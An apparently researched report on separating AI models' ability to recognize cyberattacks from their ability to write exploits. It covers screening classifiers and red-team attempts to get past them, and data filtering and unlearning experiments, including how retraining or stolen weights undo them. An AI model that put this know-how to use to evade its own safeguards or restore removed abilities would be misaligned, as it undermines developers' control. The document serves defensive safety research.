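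### Finding flaws in real software

Companies' experience with these models provides evidence beyond benchmarks about how well they find vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

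The increase doesn't measure how much better the model was at finding flaws. The project came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so organizations could spend far more on searching. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

Other AI tools had already scanned the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, before Mythos Preview reviewed it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that AI was already very good at finding flaws. Alternatively, curl may have had few flaws left to find, in which case testing on it can't distinguish a good reviewer from an excellent one.

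The maintainers nevertheless noted that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Four false alarms are few for such a large program, but they made up 80% of the reported vulnerabilities.

Epoch AI had more evidence on exploits. It combined the benchmarks it had collected into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws. The advance in finding them was less clear, and was probably more a matter of fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. Part of this difference may come from the available tests, since models could still improve their scores on the exploit benchmarks but not on the tests of finding flaws.

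### Recognizing a flaw when shown where it is

AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. But a model that recognizes a flaw in a short piece of code hasn't necessarily shown that it could find that code in a project with thousands of files, so AISLE's result may not mean that defenders can find flaws without a restricted model.

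*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, tries to separate recognizing a flaw from finding one. It uses nine flaws that Mythos had found, with the code restored to its state before each fix. Several models could identify every flaw when told exactly where it was and what to look for. The benchmark then tests whether models can find and describe the same flaws without that help.

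The first result is limited evidence because flaws were kept only if Claude Opus 4.7 could identify them with help. Telling a model what to look for also gives away much of the answer. The result does show that weaker models can understand at least some of Mythos's discoveries when they don't have to find the flaws themselves.

AISLE's claim would be strong evidence of good judgment only if the small models also called the patched versions of the same code safe, as in the paired tests of Cichoń and Dmitruk. A small model that calls everything dangerous would "recognize" all of Mythos's discoveries.

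OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel shows how much work follows the discovery of a possible flaw. Its system used separate stages to look for flaws, validate them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. In one run, it validated 948 flaws that could let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per validated flaw. This defensive work included exploitation, as it did in the qmail case.

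### Screening requests instead of removing abilities

Developers can also leave a model's abilities intact and control who may use them. Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Mythos and Fable. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that screen users' requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair.

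A probe first screens every conversation and flags those that may involve harmful security work. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long tasks carried out by agents.

Screening requests in two stages can use less compute and be more accurate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe flags 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The second model then checks the flagged requests, confirming 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the second model processes only about 51,000. The system blocks about 940 of the 1,000 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, whereas the probe alone would have blocked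 nearly 50,000 harmless ones.

This approach uses judging to control generation. It needs a system that can recognize requests for attacks, but the model itself can keep the ability to carry out those attacks.

### What the screens allow

Anthropic sorts security requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. *Section 3*, a summary of its policy for Mythos Preview, describes three tiers: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use (which includes developing exploits), and dual use (which includes detecting vulnerabilities). Opus 5 blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, meaning authorized attacks that test a system's security, for ordinary users, but it allows them to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

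The same users can't have Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which consist of machine instructions. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Its rules don't follow the distinction between generating and judging, since they allow writing a patch, which is generating, but block looking for a flaw in a compiled program, which is judging.

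The reasoning works less well for open-source software, since attackers can read that code too. An attacker could use Opus 5 to find a flaw in such a program, then a model without similar safeguards to write the exploit. The line also makes closed-source products harder for outsiders to check. As thezvi observes, it favours companies that share only compiled programs.

Defenders who need more can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Accepted users can have the model research and verify vulnerabilities, for example for bug bounties, and companies can also apply to use it for penetration testing. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, to a limited group of users, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Face à Mythos 5, OpenAI lance une version enrichie de GPT-5.5-Cyber*.

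When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's security capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. A user whose request is blocked therefore loses Fable 5.1's additional capability but can usually still get whatever help Opus 4.8 can provide within its own safeguards.

### What screening costs and where it can fail

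Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers set in training), any real difference between their scores comes from the safeguards. Comparing them is therefore cleaner than comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5, though it measures the loss in performance from screening rather than from withholding training. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands. The safeguards caused this loss even though the tasks had nothing to do with security.

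Anthropic can adjust how often its safeguards intervene, whereas a developer who had removed an ability from a model would have no such setting. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. It expected about 85% fewer interventions with Opus 5. For Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin again because the model was better at attacks, so that model's users get more false alarms than users of Opus 5.

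Attempts to get past the screens have mostly failed. In Anthropic's internal test, an automated attacker could make 400 calls to a protected model, see when the screens blocked it, and go back to try another approach. Its tasks included encrypting a victim's files and exploiting known flaws, and it rarely succeeded against Opus 5. Among outside testers, Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely, and 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. A government or criminal group could spend much more time, and Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

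Without the extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than the other models Anthropic tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It therefore depends more heavily on its classifiers.

Screening also works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the probe or the second classifier, and so can anyone who downloads published weights. Preventing misuse in those cases would require a model that lacks the ability itself, for example because the developer filtered its training data.

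## Experiments that remove knowledge from models

If a developer keeps attack material out of a model's training data, the model may become worse at recognizing attacks as well as at writing them. Researchers can test this by training several models that differ only in whether their training data included the material, then measuring both abilities. Comparing released models can't settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways.

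Researchers have run experiments of this kind with toxic language, medicine and biology, and have also tried to make finished models forget facts about cybersecurity. Where they measured recognition, models could usually still recognize a topic after losing much of their ability to write about it, but the models did worse at finer distinctions within the topic.

### Filtering toxic text

Researchers have measured how well models both write and recognize toxic text. Of the kinds of text measured this way, it is the closest parallel to attacks, because developers don't want models to write insults and threats, but websites want models that can flag them.

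In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. An automatic classifier gave each page a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed every page that scored above a chosen threshold. For one model, they instead removed the least toxic pages.

To measure generation, they had each model continue a set of opening passages and counted how often the classifier rated the results as toxic. To measure identification, they first fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text from three collections. They then ran four tests on new examples, two from one collection and one from each of the others. The score was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a toxic example above a harmless one. The table shows average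 changes relative to a model trained on all the pages.

| Pages removed | Data left | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
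| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Preventing half of toxic generation reduced identification by only 5% on average, but the loss was larger on hard cases. On two of the four tests, the strictest filter lowered AUC by less than two points. On the other two, which came from DynaHate, a collection of deliberately difficult hate speech, AUC fell from 89.0% to 82.1% and from 84.2% to 75.6%. Guessing gives 50%, so on the last test the model lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing (8.6 of 34.2 points). Attackers also choose cases that are hard to recognize, so the DynaHate results are probably the better guide for security.

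The strictest filter also removed 39% of the training data, which might have made the model worse at everything. The model's scores on ordinary question answering did fall. But less data can't be the whole explanation, because a different filter removed 54% of the data, targeting low-quality pages, and raised toxicity identification by 1.8%.

Models trained on data that kept more toxic text identified toxicity best on all four tests, though the improvement was small (1.4%). Longpre and colleagues list two sets of scores for models trained on all of C4, and these differ by 1.9 points on one test, so part of the improvement could be chance.

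Every model was fine-tuned on labelled examples before the test, and the filtered models still did worse. A developer who filters out attacks may therefore be unable to recover the lost performance by fine-tuning on a modest set of labelled examples.

Almost any model that can write a sentence can write an insult, so filtering toxic text out of the training data mainly changes how often it does. Writing an exploit, however, takes skill that filtering might remove entirely.

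### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the problem of lost data by adding toxic text to a fixed amount of clean text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%. The more 4chan posts a model was trained on, the better it detected toxicity.

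They also trained probes to separate toxic from harmless text. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate on the model with 25% 4chan posts than on the model with none. The difference was larger among the best probes.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model represents a concept more distinctly when it has seen more examples of it. A model has to store more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some concepts must overlap. If each concept i corresponds to a direction v_i of length 1, they define its entanglement as

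E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it has the same direction as another concept. In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. The researchers made some patterns rare in the training data and found that these patterns became less entangled as they became more common.

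A distinct direction is also easier to steer a model away from. Li and colleagues shifted the models' activations away from the toxic direction as they generated text. Without this steering, models trained on more 4chan data wrote more toxic text. With it, they wrote less toxic text than steered models trained only on C4, although the benefit reversed when the share of 4chan data became too large.

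For security, this suggests leaving attack material in the training data and using the model's clearer concept of an attack to prevent misuse, much as screening classifiers on released models do. But neither steering nor those classifiers offer protection once outsiders have the model's weights.

### Documents, tokens and loss masking

A developer can also filter out parts of a document instead of the whole. For example, an article about the unguarded allocation might describe the missing check, explain how to use the overflow to take control of the program, and end with the corrected line of code.

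In document filtering, a classifier scores the whole article, and the developer discards it if the score is too high. This keeps the exploit instructions out of the training data, but it also removes the description of the flaw and the correction.

In token filtering, a classifier labels each token separately. Let m_t be 0 if token x_t belongs to the exploit instructions and 1 otherwise. Training reduces the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. With loss masking, the loss is

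L = − Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The exploit tokens contribute nothing to this sum, so the model is not directly trained to produce them. But it still reads them when it predicts later tokens, such as those in the corrected line.

Token removal uses the same formula but also replaces every exploit token with a placeholder. The placeholder shows the model that a token is missing, but not which one.

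Loss masking is the most direct attempt to let a model read attacks without learning to write them. Suppose a training document contains a script followed by the sentence "This script steals saved passwords." If the developer masks the script, the model is not trained to write it. To predict the word "steals", however, the model has to learn which features of the script reveal the theft. Defenders want this kind of knowledge, but some of it might also help the model write such a script.

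*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares the three methods on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small can't do much that is dangerous, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

Medical content was scattered widely through the training data, with about 77% of documents containing at least one medical token. In the documents that the classifier would discard as medical, about half the tokens weren't medical. Token filtering can remove the scattered medical tokens and keep the nonmedical ones. For the same loss of medical ability, it reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did.

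Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown, which is the computing power used to train a filtered model divided by the power needed to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

The equivalent differences in model size are smaller than these numbers, because the researchers increased model size and training data together, so computing power grew with roughly the square of model size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters (1.8 billion / √7,000). With document filtering, it was comparable to an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

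The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to medicine. When they answered health questions in their own words, the models with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model; one wrote, for example, that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

### What the filtered models could still recognize

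Rathi and Radford measured recognition, and the result depended on how fine a distinction they tested. They first trained probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the difference was smaller for larger models.

They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. Compared with the unfiltered model, the model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often, and the model with loss masking refused them slightly less often. Neither refused noticeably more ordinary requests than the unfiltered model. Document filtering worked badly in this test because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

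In a harder test, probes had to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. On the 61-million-parameter models, the probes were much less accurate with token filtering than with document filtering or no filtering. Rathi and Radford describe this result for token filtering as a whole, so nothing indicates that masking preserved the finer distinction. They ran this test only on small models, and the difference might shrink in larger ones, as it did in the simpler test.

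Their explanation is that a filtered model learns to distinguish material it has trained on from material it hasn't. Similarly, someone who knows no Hungarian can see that a page is in a foreign language and decline to translate it, but can't tell whether it is a recipe or a threat.

A model can refuse a request for an exploit just by recognizing an unfamiliar topic, but to review a software package it has to judge whether the particular code is an attack. A backup program and a password-stealing program may both read private files and send them over the network.

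The same explanation covers why filtering hurt recognition of toxicity more than recognition of medicine. Most toxic text consists of ordinary words, which a filtered model has seen in harmless contexts, while much medical text consists of terms it has hardly seen. Security includes both kinds of material. Instructions for exploiting memory errors use specialized terms, so a filtered model would probably still recognize the topic. Malicious scripts mostly use the same commands as harmless ones, so filtering would probably hurt recognition of them more, as it did with toxic text.

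A filtered model would still have learned what ordinary code looks like, which a judge needs under Bayes' rule. It could flag unfamiliar code, but this would also produce false alarms on harmless but unusual code.

### Retraining a filtered model

Outsiders who have a model's weights can retrain it to restore a missing ability. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model had to be retrained on before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared filtering the training data with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a trained model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random direction.

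For the largest models, retraining took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 13 times as much after token removal. Undoing masking therefore took about a quarter as much text as undoing removal. This suggests that learning to read medical text makes it easier for a model to learn to write it later, which is a drawback of masking, the method that otherwise looks best for defenders.

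Filtering has also worked in larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. They used a list of terms to flag documents. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and restored some of them.

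The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about those topics, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. In security, a defender could give a filtered model a report on a new attack and ask it to look for the signs described there, and an attacker could give it a tutorial on writing exploits. Defenders might gain more, because looking for described signs is probably easier than following such a tutorial, but this experiment was about biology and doesn't show whether they would.

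Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They discarded the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training data. They then used some of the discarded documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text:

θ ← θ + η · ∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, ℓ its loss on the medical text, and η the step size. Ordinary training uses a minus sign instead of the plus.

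The table shows results for their largest models, which had about a billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show how much each method raised the model's loss on correct test answers, so higher numbers mean a greater drop in ability. The last column shows how much medical text it took to undo the removal, by the same standard Rathi and Radford used.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens to undo |
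|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token removal | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

DETER was about 20 times harder to undo than document filtering alone. It was also the most selective method, raising the loss on medicine about seven times as much as the loss on biology, compared with about three times for token removal. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data, and retraining eventually undid every method.

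This is consistent with the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, because the two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered one, and a model can make some of that progress just by learning how such articles are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, which requires specific facts.

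All four methods did more damage to biology than to other subjects. Biology is related to medicine roughly as code review is related to exploit writing, so removing knowledge of exploit writing would probably cause some loss in code review too. The main experiments with DETER didn't test whether models could still recognize medical text.

### Forgetting cybersecurity

Some researchers have tried to remove security knowledge from finished models through unlearning. They usually measure success with the cybersecurity part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) judged 20 of 128 sampled questions to be harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions.

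Their method, LIRA, changes how a model interprets an instruction. For unlearning, they first train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether an instruction asks for unwanted knowledge. They then adjust the model until this classifier can no longer tell, while keeping its responses to harmless instructions the same. They repeat both steps with a newly trained classifier. If g(m) stands for the activations that instruction m produces and c for the classifier's estimate that the instruction is unwanted, the adjustment reduces the average of

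c(g(m))

over the unwanted instructions.

LIRA lowered the WMDP accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, from 58% to 37%. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would perform at chance on 108 of the 128 sampled questions and could still answer the 20 harmless ones. If it got all 20 right, its accuracy would be (0.25 · 108 + 20) / 128, or 37%. LIRA's result matches this figure, but a model that had lost some of its knowledge of every topic could also score 37%.

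Easley and Farquhar also measured how well models predicted written answers to dangerous questions. They compared LIRA with RMU and gradient difference, a simpler method that raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on wanted ones.

| Model and method | Accuracy at choosing answers (WMDP) | Loss on dangerous written answers | Loss on harmless computing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −21.2 points | +5.4 | 0.0 |
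| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | −24.0 points | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, gradient difference | −1.1 points | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA | −22.2 points | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | −18.7 points | +1.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference | −1.4 points | +5.2 | +1.1 |

The ability to choose the right answer and the ability to write it clearly changed by different amounts. After gradient difference, Gemma assigned extremely low probability to the correct written answers but still chose the right option almost as often as before. By contrast, of the methods tested, RMU lowered Gemma's accuracy at choosing answers the most and raised its loss on written answers the least.

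After gradient difference, the model had a high loss on one particular answer but could still choose the right fact from a list. This looks like what a defender wants, a model that can judge but not generate. However, the model might still be able to express the same idea in other words, and choosing the right fact from a list is much easier than recognizing a disguised attack. The method also damaged the model's answers to harmless computing questions.

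These results also show a problem with using WMDP to measure success. WMDP tests whether a model can select correct answers, not whether it can write an exploit. A method that removed exploit writing but left recognition intact might therefore barely change the score and look like a failure, while a method that made the model unable to recognize dangerous techniques would look like a success.

LIRA in particular seems likely to harm recognition, because its training is designed to hide the difference between dangerous and harmless instructions. After this training, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable in the model's activations. A developer who screens requests with a probe would lose much of the signal the probe uses.

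Knowledge that a model no longer expresses is often recoverable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) concludes that none of the unlearning methods it reviewed achieves true forgetting.

### A decisive experiment

None of these studies removes exploit writing and then measures how well the model recognizes attacks it hasn't seen. An experiment that did both would need five models of the same size, trained from scratch on the same data with these differences:

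| Model | Treatment of exploits and instructions for writing them |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | The model reads them and learns to predict them |
| Document filtering | The developer discards every document that contains them |
| Token removal | Placeholders replace them |
| Loss masking | The model reads them but gets no training in predicting them |
| Control | They stay in, and placeholders replace an equal amount of unrelated technical text |

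The control shows how much ability a model loses just from having less training text. Descriptions of flaws, patches and activity logs should stay in every version, except where document filtering removes them along with an exploit. The researchers could also vary the amount of exploit material, as Li and colleagues did with 4chan data, to see whether the two abilities change at different rates.

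The unfiltered model must be able to write some exploits, or there will be no ability for filtering to remove. Small models could start with short programs that can be exploited with a single well-chosen input. After the main training, all five models should get the same brief training in answering "attack" or "harmless", so that none fails just because the question is unfamiliar. This step should train the models to produce only the verdicts, because training them to produce the attack text as well would teach them to write the attacks they are judging.

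To test exploit writing, the researchers would give each model a program, a description of its flaw and a fixed number of attempts. An exploit would succeed if it read a secret from the vulnerable version and failed on the patched one. The test should use only flaws made public after the training data ended. The researchers should repeat it with a tutorial in the prompt, and again after retraining the models on a fixed number of exploits, because either can restore an ability that filtering removed.

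The researchers would test recognition on about 400 attacks of types that appear nowhere in training, each paired with a similar-looking harmless item, and on about 10,000 ordinary harmless items. For example, a program that steals passwords could be paired with a backup program. They would set each model's threshold to flag 1% of the ordinary items, then compare recall. With 400 attacks, a fall in recall from 90% to 80% would be about four times the expected random error. They should separately report false alarms on the similar-looking items, the accuracy of probes, and whether the models can explain what each attack would do.

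The results then come down to two numbers for each filtered model:

writing kept = (exploit success after filtering) / (exploit success without filtering)

recognition kept = (recall after filtering − 1%) / (recall without filtering − 1%)

Suppose the unfiltered model exploits 40% of the flaws and recognizes 81% of the attacks. If the masked model exploits 4% and recognizes 73%, it has kept 10% of its ability to write exploits and 90% of its ability to recognize attacks. This would be strong evidence that a developer can separate the two abilities, provided that false alarms on the similar-looking items didn't rise. If the masked model instead recognizes only 33%, it has kept about 40% of its ability to recognize attacks. If the control model has kept nearly all of that ability, this result would support the view that recognizing attacks depends on the knowledge used to write them.

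The models might also keep recognizing obvious attacks but miss those whose steps each look harmless. That would mean filtering had removed their ability to work out consequences but not their ability to notice surface clues.

Comparing the masked model with the token-removal model would show whether reading attacks helps a model recognize or write them. If both models write equally few exploits but the masked model recognizes more attacks, then masking lets a model learn to recognize attacks without learning to write them. If the masked model still writes many exploits and the token-removal model doesn't, then reading exploits is enough to learn to write them.

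It is also possible that no kind of filtering reduces exploit writing much. Without cyber training, Claude Opus 5 became far better at writing exploits than its predecessor, so much of the skill may come from ordinary programming. In that case, the experiment couldn't show whether recognition survives the loss of exploit writing, but it would show that filtering out exploits is a poor way to prevent models from writing them.
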